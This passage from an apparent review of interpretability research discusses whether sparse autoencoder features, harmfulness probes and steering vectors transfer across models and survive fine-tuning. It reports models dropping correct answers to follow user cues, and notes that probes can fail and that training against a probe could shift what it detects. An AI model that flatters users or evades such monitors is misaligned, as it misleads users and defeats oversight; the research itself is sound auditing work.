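Many researchers hoped that SAEs would list all of a network's features, which could in principle let someone verify that a model never lies. Paulo and Belrose point out that this hope depends on there being a single correct decomposition that SAEs can find. They prefer to treat a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. On that view, the descriptions "phishing" and "login credentials plus theft" can both be right, just as a map can divide a country by county or by river basin.

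Barez and colleagues take a similar position in their late-2026 survey, advising researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition instead of the true features. Their theoretical reason is that the activations may not determine a unique dictionary, which is known as the identifiability problem. Classical results guarantee a unique sparse description when the true feature directions overlap little. In the example, the phishing direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the theft direction, so two descriptions fit. Barez and colleagues think strong overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models.

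The strongest evidence that sparse features are in the network is that the stable ones recur in nearly every run, carry most of the information the model needs for its predictions, and largely disappear when the network is random. Features produced by an arbitrary division of activation space would not behave like this. Interventions can add evidence for individual features, as when OpenAI's researchers steered GPT-4o with the "toxic persona" feature. Barez and colleagues suggest checking whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether these changes affect anything else.

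The evidence suggests that common features and the broad regions of activation space belong to the network, while the SAE largely determines how finely a region is divided and where the boundaries fall. An auditor can still use an SAE's dictionary to show that a particular entry affects behaviour, but not to show that a model has no feature for deceiving users, because that requires a complete list of features. It is also harder to compare a base model's dictionary with one trained on its chat version, since some differences may come only from the random seed.

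Some researchers are trying to change the network instead. Barez and colleagues describe fine-tuning a language model together with its SAE, so that the activations become sparse sums of nearly perpendicular dictionary directions. Each activation then has a single description that an SAE can recover reliably. But the result holds for the modified model, so a company would have to deploy that version of its assistant for the dictionary to apply.

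## Do different models learn the same representations?

Researchers often use findings on small open models to predict what larger closed ones contain, because outsiders usually can't read a closed model's activations. These predictions hold only if separately trained models are alike in some ways, and researchers disagree about which ways.

### Two ways to compare activations

To compare two models' representations, researchers run the same inputs through both models and compare how the inputs relate to one another in each. They can't compare the activations number by number, because the models may have different numbers of dimensions and their axes have no common meaning.

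Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure, which uses all the pairs of inputs at once. For each model, researchers subtract the mean activation and compute the dot product of every pair of activations, which gives an *n*-by-*n* table *K*. Then

CKA = Σ *K*<sub>A</sub>(*i*, *j*) *K*<sub>B</sub>(*i*, *j*) / √[Σ *K*<sub>A</sub>(*i*, *j*)² × Σ *K*<sub>B</sub>(*i*, *j*)²],

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. This is the cosine between the two tables, read as long lists of numbers. It equals 1 if one model's activations are a rotated and rescaled copy of the other's. A more general linear map, such as the one that relates the last layers of models with identical predictions, can lower it.

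Nearest-neighbour overlap is a local measure. For each input *i*, researchers list the *k* inputs whose activations lie closest to it in model A, *N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*), and in model B, *N*<sub>B</sub>(*i*). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

overlap = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) ∩ *N*<sub>B</sub>(*i*)| / *k*.

Suppose two models represent each of five requests by a single number. They agree on four requests, but model A puts T at 15 and model B puts it at −2. With *k* = 2, the neighbours are:

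| Request | Position in A | Position in B | Neighbours in A | Neighbours in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | Q, R | Q, T | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | P, R | P, R | 2 |
| R | 3 | 3 | P, Q | P, Q | 2 |
| S | 7 | 7 | Q, R | Q, R | 2 |
| T | 15 | −2 | R, S | P, Q | 0 |

The models share 7 of 10 neighbours, so the overlap is 0.7. Picking two neighbours at random from the other four requests would get one right on average, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.5. CKA is only 0.05, because T lies far from the rest in model A and dominates its table. If model B put T at 100, every request would have the same neighbours in both models and the overlap would be 1, but CKA would be 0.85.

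### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola claimed that models' representations grow more alike as the models become more capable, even across different architectures, training data and types of input. They proposed that the representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, and named the idea after Plato's theory that ordinary things are imperfect copies of ideal ones.

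They tested the claim by giving 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. For each pair of models, they measured the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours at the best-matching layers. Overlap was higher for more capable language models. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that they reported only a very weak trend with CKA.

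Huh and colleagues proposed three pressures that push models towards similar representations. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. Larger models are more likely to find a solution that other models also find. Deep networks also tend to favour simple solutions, which narrows the options further. The researchers thought the more basic cause was that photographs and sentences record the same world. A model that predicts captions and a model that recognises photographs would both benefit from representing a harbour as more like a beach than a library.

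Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that similarity scores can't show what a representation is about. They draw on an old problem in the philosophy of mind. If a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light, its causes alone don't settle whether it represents only dogs or also badly lit horses. The same question could remain even if two models' representations matched perfectly. For example, two assistants might group the same requests together because of their alarming wording. A probe for one assistant would then probably have a counterpart in the other, but neither probe would necessarily detect harm.

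### Correcting for chance

Similarity scores can also rise with model size even when the models have learned nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes two ways this happens.

The CKA expected by chance rises with the effective number of dimensions in which the models' activations vary. If researchers shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, the average CKA is √(*D*<sub>A</sub>*D*<sub>B</sub>)/(*n* − 1), where *D* is each model's effective number of dimensions and *n* is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs and 200 such dimensions in each model, unrelated activations have a CKA of about 0.2, and with 400 dimensions about 0.4. The chance level of neighbour overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1), where *k* is the number of neighbours compared. It is about 0.01 here, however wide the models are.

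Deeper models can appear more similar by chance. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, and the highest of 2,304 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the pairing many times and rerunning the whole procedure on each shuffle, including the search for the best layers. They choose a threshold *τ* that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and convert a raw score *s* to (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), which leaves a perfect score at 1. Scores below *τ*, which chance could easily produce, become 0.

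Across 204 pairs of vision and language models tested on the original images and captions, the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with the vision models about which inputs were neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours were. Tests with video encoders in place of image models gave the same pattern.

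Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. They see it as a refinement of the original Platonic hypothesis, because models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours. Given their results, the evidence for global convergence is weak, but they haven't ruled it out.

### Neighbours, distances and layers

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. In the five-request example, the tree is P–Q–R–S–T for model A and T–P–Q–R–S for model B,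 so the models share three of four links.

On the same 204 pairs, tree overlap remained after calibration and generally grew with model size, as neighbour overlap did. The researchers then gave less weight to a shared link if the models disagreed about its length. At one setting, a 10% disagreement cut a link's weight by about 60%, and the scores fell to 39% of their original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. As they tightened the requirement further, the trend with model size flattened for both measures. This evidence suggests that models converge on which inputs are related, but much less on the distances between them.

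In October 2026, *From Plato to Aristotle*, by Shi, Han and colleagues, questioned both revisions. They proved that every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour if no two distances are equal. These links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increased with model size.

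They also object that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend. The threshold *τ* depends on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers with the best real match. Suppose a small model scores 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4, and a larger one scores 0.6 with a threshold of 0.55. Their calibrated scores are 0.17 and 0.11, so the larger model now seems less similar. The table gives the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size in four families, averaged over the vision models.

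| Language models | Raw CKA | After calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared the models using only the middle layer or only the last layer, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

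That conclusion seems right, but their own evidence is also fragile. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Shi and colleagues had also predicted that LLaMA-1 would keep its trend if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but the trend reversed. The results also depended on how they prepared the activations. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, a simpler normalisation changed the trend for CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and for neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. So even the neighbour result, which had held up after calibration, depends on a choice that has no obviously correct answer.

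Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. Koepke and colleagues reported in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on larger test sets. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. With more images, the ten nearest ones lie closer, so the measure tests finer distinctions. For example, two models may agree that harbours resemble one another but disagree about which two are most alike. If *k*, the number of neighbours compared, grows in proportion to the number of images, the overlap stays roughly stable.

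The overlap between pairs of small Pythia models that differed only in their random seed barely shrank as the test set grew. An open model and a closed assistant are probably less alike than those pairs but more alike than a vision model and a language model, since companies train on text that overlaps but is not identical.

### Why models might share neighbours but not distances

Bangachev and colleagues explain the pattern with a model based on superposition, in which each input has a few attributes that are the same for every network. Each network represents an attribute along its own direction and with its own strength, and training on finite data adds noise. Requests to empty a stranger's bank account and to write a phishing email share several attributes, so their representations lie close together in any good network. One network may weight "theft" twice as heavily as another, which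 changes the distances but leaves most neighbours the same.

Researchers trained SAEs on many models and compared the sparse features instead of the original activations. The features often agreed more closely across models than the activations did. This suggests that separately trained networks share some of the structure SAEs find, even though the dictionaries vary with the seed. Pairs of language models and text-embedding models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as the noise term predicts. If the same holds for concepts, findings about rare ones would be the least likely to carry over from open models.

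The way two networks are trained could also make their distances differ. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their input using only linear maps. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs had distances that matched within the tolerance the researchers had set in advance, however much training data they used. With the penalty, the distances matched reliably once there was enough data. This shows that training details can determine the geometry. Results from ordinary image networks were less clear-cut, so the study doesn't establish how much training details matter in a language model.

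### Untrained models are alike too

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, the opposite of what we would expect if convergence came from learning about the same world. They compared models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. For the 14 models they also tested without training, the average CKA was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 with trained weights. Neighbour overlap was also higher without training, at 0.592 against 0.435.

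Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity between language models comes from the architecture. Transformers all have a residual stream and combine earlier tokens in a similar way, so even with random weights they presumably preserve much of the text's structure. That would fit the finding that SAEs trained on random networks still produce features with good labels. With only 800 inputs, the raw CKA values are affected by the width problem, but neighbour overlap isn't, and it supports the same conclusion.

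Given this result, a high similarity score is not evidence of shared learning until researchers have compared it with the score for untrained copies. Trained models may still have learned something in common. Untrained networks might group requests by the words they contain, and trained ones by what they mean, so the score could fall after training even if the models' groupings by meaning had become more alike.

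Similarity also depended on the stage of computation. Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before this layer and 0.274 after it. They expect findings about how models process their input to carry over between models, but not most findings about how late layers produce an answer.

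Models' representations were more similar on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics problems. A probe trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly was 66% accurate on another, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate.

### Moving a tool from one model to another

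Similarity scores are indirect evidence about whether tools transfer between models. Researchers can also move a tool from one model to another and see whether it works. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned two maps, each linear with a constant added, between the residual streams of a smaller and a larger model from the same family. They trained one map to predict the larger model's activations on ordinary text from the smaller one's, and the other to do the reverse. They also penalised the maps if converting an activation to the other model's space and back changed it.

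If *U* and *D* are the matrices of the upward and downward maps, a steering vector *v* from the smaller model becomes *Uv* in the larger one. A probe with weights *w* uses the downward map instead. Its score on a large-model activation *x* is *w*·(*Dx* + *c*), where *c* is the downward map's constant. This is the same as applying the weights *D*ᵀ*w* directly to *x* and shifting the threshold. An SAE uses the downward map for its encoder and the upward map for its decoder.

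Chen and colleagues first tested the maps by running the early layers of one model, mapping the activation into the other model, and running that model's remaining layers. Mapping from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B gave a next-token loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the smaller model alone and 2.36 for the larger. Mapping from 9B to 2B worked better, with a loss of 2.73. At least for this pair, a linear map preserves much but not all of the information.

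Probes transferred well in the one pair tested, two Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters. A probe trained on the smaller model and applied to the larger model's activations, mapped into the smaller model's space, was about as accurate on average over eight classification tasks as a probe trained on the larger model.

SAEs transferred less well. An SAE transferred to Gemma 2 9B left up to 42% of the variance unexplained, partly because a smaller model's dictionary can cover only as many dimensions as that model has. But in the Pythia pair, starting a new SAE's training from a transferred one cut the computation needed to explain about 90% of the variance by 30–50%.

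Steering vectors that make Gemma answer in a particular language transferred between the 2B and 9B models with mixed results. For some languages the transferred vector worked about as well as one built in the target model, and for others it had almost no effect. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors that make the model follow formatting instructions transferred less well than the language vectors.

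To see which features transfer, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" could become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish." A feature that responds to the last comma in a list is active on both sentences, while a feature for food is active only on the first. In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while content features mostly transferred either well or badly. Harm and deception are matters of content, so an auditor can't tell from a map's good average result whether those concepts transferred.

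All these pairs came from the same model family, with the same tokeniser and training data. It should be easier to match representations between a model and its post-trained version, because post-training starts from the original model's weights, and harder between models from different companies.

### What each use requires

High neighbour overlap between two networks doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will transfer from one to the other. The plain network from the earlier example stores (*a*, *b*), where *a* marks harm and *b* marks money, and the scrambled one stores (*ab*, *b*). Both group the requests into the same four clusters. If each cluster is large and has the same internal layout in both networks, neighbour overlap is 1, yet no linear probe can separate harmful from harmless requests in the scrambled network.

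A probe can transfer between two networks without high CKA. If one network stores (*a*, *b*) and another stores (10*a*, *b*), their CKA is only about 0.71, but a linear map relates them exactly and a probe transfers perfectly through it. Anyone who wants to move a probe or a steering vector should therefore test directly for a linear map on the concept they care about. Fitting the map requires activations from both models, so companies can do this for their own models, but outsiders can't do it for a closed assistant.

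Outsiders can still predict whether the method will work on a closed model. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in each of 13 models by repeating the same procedure, without moving any vector between them. Lu and colleagues found that hundreds of characters lie in nearly the same order along the main direction in three models. These results support the prediction that difference-in-means will also find a refusal direction in a closed assistant, as long as its developers trained it in a similar way. The prediction depends on models sharing a kind of structure, but their activations don't need to have the same geometry.

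Directional ablation and activation capping depend on angles and distances, which a linear map between models may not preserve. Angles and distances also seem to differ most between separately trained models. A company using activation capping to limit its assistant's drift from its usual character would have to measure the axis and threshold again in each new model, even if it had a good map from the old one.

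## Do directions and probes survive further training?

Developers often release several models from one base model, such as a chat assistant and later a reasoning model. An auditor who has built a harmfulness probe for one model would like to reuse it on the next instead of labelling requests, extracting activations and fitting a probe again. Because the models share their starting weights, the auditor may not need a map between their activations, as they would if the models had been trained separately.

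Each tool survives further training under different conditions. A linear probe for harmful requests keeps working as long as harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones and the threshold still falls between them, even if everything else about the activations changes. A steering vector keeps working only if later layers still respond to it in the same way. An SAE keeps working only if its dictionary still reconstructs the activations accurately and its labels still describe when each entry is active.

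### Early evidence that fine-tuning reuses what is there

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes two 2024 studies that gave reason for optimism about whether directions and probes survive further training. Jain and colleagues trained models on simple synthetic tasks and found that fine-tuning added a thin wrapper on top of existing capabilities. Prakash and colleagues studied how a model tracks which entity has which attribute, and found that the same components did this before and after fine-tuning, but more strongly afterwards.

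*Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) probed copies of a model saved during pretraining and found that concepts related to trustworthiness were already linearly separable in the middle layers after the early part of pretraining. It also made a first attempt to steer a fine-tuned model with vectors taken from those copies.

*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) trained probes on base models to predict the models' answers to questions about various entities. It then applied the same probes to the instruction-tuned versions, which had learned to refuse such questions. For many attributes, the probes' predictions correlated strongly with the answers the tuned models gave when jailbroken, so learning to refuse had not erased the information.

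### Moving a harmfulness probe to a successor

Tsatsos ran this test for harmful requests in October 2026, using four base models that each had two successors. One successor was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with its stronger model R1. The other was the chat model that the base model's developer had released.

Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is not. Tsatsos scored each probe only on types of prompt missing from its training data, then applied the base model's probe, unchanged, to the successors. The table also shows how far the safety direction, which is the difference in means between unsafe and safe prompts, rotated in each successor.

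| Base model | AUC on the base model | AUC on the distilled model | Turn | AUC on the chat model | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

The AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, although the direction had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The size of the turn didn't predict the change in AUC. Results were similar on 1,974 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether assistants refuse too readily, where the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The samples are small, and a loss of about 0.045 can't be ruled out for one distilled model.

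Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way as the safety direction, but from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Under distillation, they turned about as much as the safety direction did. Fine-tuning seems to move the whole space of activations somewhat, and the safety direction moves with it.

### Why a large turn costs so little

Suppose the harmful and harmless requests form two round Gaussian clouds of equal spread, with centres 3 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction. The probe's AUC is then Φ(3/√2), or about 0.983, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the direction between the centres then turns by 30 degrees, the separation along the old probe's direction falls to cos 30°, or 0.87, of its original value. This leaves 2.6 standard deviations and an AUC of about 0.967.

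Tsatsos's probes started from AUCs nearer 0.90, where the same calculation predicts a loss of about 0.03. They beat that prediction partly because the classes were further apart in the successors. In all eight cases, a fresh probe trained on the successor separated the classes better than the base model's probe did on the base model. For Qwen2.5-14B and its chat version, the average AUCs correspond to a separation of about 1.8 standard deviations in the base model and 2.3 in the chat version. The base model's probe reached a separation of about 2.05 on the chat version, so it did better there than on the base model.

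A direction can also turn without reducing the old probe's ability to separate the classes. If the difference between the class means goes from (3, 0) to (3, 1.73), it has turned by 30 degrees, but a probe that reads only the first number still gets a separation of 3. A new probe could also use the second number, but if that number has a standard deviation of 3 for reasons unrelated to harm, the new probe reaches a separation of only about 3.06. The old probe then keeps 98% of the available separation.

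On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a fresh probe found, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles alone. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is in directions the probe doesn't read. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from four model families and the chat models showed no consistent pattern.

Other tools tolerate less rotation. If an auditor ablates the old direction after a 30-degree turn, part of the class difference remains in the activations, at half its full length (sin 30° = 0.5). Tsatsos did not measure behaviour, so the practical effect is unknown. Activation capping uses a fixed threshold, so it could also go wrong after a turn that barely affects how a probe ranks requests.

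### A probe can transfer and still read the wrong thing

Tsatsos also trained classifiers on the prompt text alone, because a probe that does no better than word counts may only be detecting keywords. On XSTest, the best text classifier reached an AUC of 0.728, far below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, the text classifier reached 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840, and for Llama-3.1-8B the gap was only 0.03.

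The OR-Bench prompts include 1,319 that sound harmful but are harmless. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of these, at most 3% of ordinary instructions, and 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts. After transfer to the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, even though the AUC had barely changed. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same when all the scores rise and the old threshold becomes too low.

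Thresholds did not carry over between datasets either. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, that threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. A company that reuses a probe would therefore need new labelled examples to reset the threshold, which removes some of the benefit of reuse.

OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of the probes' apparent errors may be labeling errors. Tsatsos also gave the models raw text without the chat template, so the probes may behave differently in deployed assistants, especially at the end of the template, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect refusal more than harm.

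*False Sense of Security* (2025) gives stronger evidence against harmfulness probes. Its probes for malicious requests were over 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. According to Tsatsos's summary, the probes relied on trigger words and instruction phrasing. Simple word-count classifiers matched them on familiar data and failed on new data in the same way. Such a probe could transfer perfectly to a successor model, because the successor receives the same words as input, but it would be no more useful there.

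### Do dictionaries transfer?

Further training can degrade an SAE in more ways than a probe, because an SAE has to reconstruct the whole activation. Retraining an SAE also takes much more compute. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the base and chat versions of three models, then swapped them. They measured how much worse the chat model predicted the next token when an SAE's reconstruction replaced the model's activations at one layer.

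Tsatsos reports that in Mistral-7B, the base model's SAE recovered 98.85% of the chat model's performance, almost as much as the chat model's own SAE (99.01%). On this scale, 0% is the performance with the activation set to zero, and 100% means nothing is lost. Setting the activation to zero wrecks the model, so even a mediocre reconstruction scores well, and neither SAE is as close to perfect as its percentage suggests. The prediction loss was 1.70 for the intact model and 10.37 with the activation zeroed, so both scores correspond to losses of about 1.8.

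Kissane and colleagues got similar results for a small Qwen model, but the SAE for Gemma v1 2B didn't transfer, which they attribute to fine-tuning having changed Gemma's weights unusually much. Even in the successful cases, they had to exclude a few extremely large activations, fewer than 1% of the total, because the transferred SAEs reconstructed them badly. They fixed this for Mistral by training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, which made it about as good as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

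In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six pairs of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Reconstruction became 7–8% worse when the researchers moved an SAE from a base model reading ordinary text to a chat model reading conversations. About 5 points of this loss came from the change of text and 2–3 from the change of model. Reconstruction worsened very little for Qwen2.5, which the researchers attribute to its base models having seen many conversations in pretraining.

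Even when reconstruction stays good, the active entries can change. Galichin and colleagues gave the base and chat models the same text and selected the roughly 13–17% of tokens whose activations differed most. For those tokens, only 10–50% of the entries active in either model were active in both. They call this feature drift, and argue that fine-tuning changes when existing features are active instead of creating new ones. Some of the mismatch may come from the SAE itself, which can switch between two nearly equivalent descriptions of an activation after a small change.

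They tested this on refusal in Gemma 2 2B, using the base model's SAE to find the 64 entries whose activity rose most on harmful requests, once in the base model and once in the chat model. The two sets shared only 5 entries. They combined each set to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, then intervened on the chat model with each approximation.

| Entries chosen by their activity in | Cosine with the refusal direction | Safe responses to harmful requests after ablation | Refusals of harmless requests after addition |
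|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

The base model's dictionary contained much of what the chat model uses to refuse, but an auditor who had looked only at the base model would have picked the wrong entries. An auditor can reuse the dictionary but has to measure again, in the chat model, which entries respond to harmful requests.

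### What is new in a chat model?

A base model's SAE can't have an entry for a concept that exists only in the chat model trained from it. To look for such concepts, researchers use crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on both models' activations at once. Each entry has one value for a given text but two dictionary directions, one for rebuilding the base model's activation and one for the chat model's. If an entry's direction for the base model has length zero, its concept seems to exist only in the chat model.

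*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this inference often fails because the training penalty can create the pattern by itself. The penalty on an entry is its value multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its two directions, which causes two problems.

- Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. Giving the entry a base direction of length ℓ leaves a squared error of (0.1 − ℓ)² and adds a penalty of *λ*ℓ. If *λ* is 0.2 or more, the cheapest choice is ℓ = 0, so the concept looks new even though the base model has it.
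- Suppose both models have the concept at strength 1. One shared entry has a penalty of 2*λ*. A chat-only entry and a base-only entry that are active together have penalties of *λ* each, which add up to the same amount. Training has no reason to prefer the shared entry.

Minder and colleagues found both problems in a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. Most of its 3,176 apparently chat-only entries turned out not to be specific to the chat model. They then trained a version that drops the penalty and keeps only a limited number of active entries, as TopK SAEs do. Under this limit, splitting a concept in two uses two of the active entries instead of one. Most of this version's chat-only entries were genuine.

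Some of these entries respond when a user states something false, and others to questions about the model's own feelings or experiences. Several respond to different triggers for refusal. One is active on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a hostile remark about French people, and another does the reverse. This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that different kinds of refusal have different directions. About 40% of the chat-only entries are active mainly on template tokens.

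To test whether the entries matter, Minder and colleagues added some of them to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and compared its next-token predictions with those of the real chat model. For the first nine tokens of a reply, where the two models differ most, the more chat-specific half of the entries closed 50% of the gap, the other half closed 6%, and all the crosscoder's entries together closed 78%. Copying the chat model's activations only at template tokens worked about as well as adding the more chat-specific half, so much of what makes the model an assistant seems to happen at those tokens.

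Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a concept learned in chat training from an old one that now appears in new situations, so their results are compatible with feature drift. The difference matters because an auditor could adjust a tool built on the base model to cover an old concept in new situations, but the tool would miss a new concept. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* also used crosscoders and found that fine-tuning for reasoning mostly repurposed features shared by the base and fine-tuned models, but also suppressed some base-model features.

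### Post-training can switch on an old circuit

Training can also change when a model uses a mechanism without changing the mechanism. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (October 2026), Gupta, Zhang and Jin studied why models abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B." They ranked attention heads by how often replacing a head's output with its output on the uncued prompt restored the correct answer. In three models, replacing the outputs of the top eight heads together restored 69–92% of the changed answers across four types of cue, while doing the same with random sets of eight restored at most 8%.

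Several results suggest that these heads predate post-training. Most base models followed cues when the questions came as plain text. Gupta and colleagues also replaced the query and output weights of these heads in an aligned model with those from its base model. The aligned model followed cues about as often as before, so these weights did not account for the difference between the two models.

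Base models rarely follow cues in chat format, largely because they can barely answer questions in that format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. The resulting model followed cues in chat format at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. The same attention heads produced much of the effect.

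The last stage of post-training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made models more susceptible to cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. Swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between the models from before and after this stage moved each model 61–73% of the way to the other's susceptibility to suggested answers.

An audit of the base model in chat format would probably have missed this weakness, although the heads behind it were already there. The finding is limited to multiple-choice questions, and the heads played only a modest role in flattery in free-form answers. With plain-text questions, however, post-training significantly reduced cue-following in four of the six model families. Post-training can also change mechanisms, as the comparison of three ways to train refusal showed.

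### Reinforcement learning and repeated training

The studies above mostly test a single round of fine-tuning or a standard chat pipeline. Tsatsos tried to include models trained by reinforcement learning alone, but their activations were almost identical to those of their base models (cosine similarity of at least 0.9998), so they provided little test of whether probes survive further training.

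Another model changed much more. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared the small model Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems. The direction that separated reasoning questions from factual ones had an average cosine of only 0.45 with its counterpart after training. A linear probe retrained on the new model still reached an AUC of 1.00, but Nabi didn't test the original probe on that model.

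In the round-cloud calculation, a cosine of 0.45 would cut the old probe's AUC to about 0.83 if the classes were originally 3 standard deviations apart, but only to 0.97 if they were 6 apart. It is also unclear what Nabi's direction represents, since word counts alone reached an AUC of 0.99. The cosine itself may be unreliable because Nabi compared unscaled activations. When Tsatsos did this, a few very large coordinates dominated the cosine, which ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 for one pair of models depending on the prompts.

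None of these studies tests long reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks, or a frontier model that its developer keeps training for months. Small turns in a direction could add up over several rounds of training. If each of three rounds turned it by 30 degrees into a new dimension, the original probe would keep 65% of the separation (0.87³), and its AUC would fall from 0.983 to about 0.92. If all three turns went the same way, the direction would end up perpendicular to the probe, and the AUC would be 0.5. Training that penalises what a probe detects could move a direction faster.

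An auditor could watch for such changes by following one model through training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a method that applies one fixed SAE to every saved copy of the model. The method records how much each dictionary entry's average activity changes and whether the change follows the reward. An entry for deception that grew more active as the reward rose would be a reason to investigate. But the dictionary contains only what the SAE learned at the start, so auditors would also have to track the reconstruction error, where concepts created during later training would show up.

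## Do models use features that people have no concepts for?

Most white-box tools work with named concepts, but training reinforces any pattern that improves a network's predictions, including patterns nobody could describe. The clearest evidence that networks use such patterns comes from image classifiers.

### Patterns in images that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For two classes with labels *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is *ρ*-useful, for some positive *ρ*, if

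E[*y*·*f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*,

where E is the average over the data. It is *γ*-robustly useful, for some positive *γ*, if

E[min<sub>δ</sub> *y*·*f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ*,

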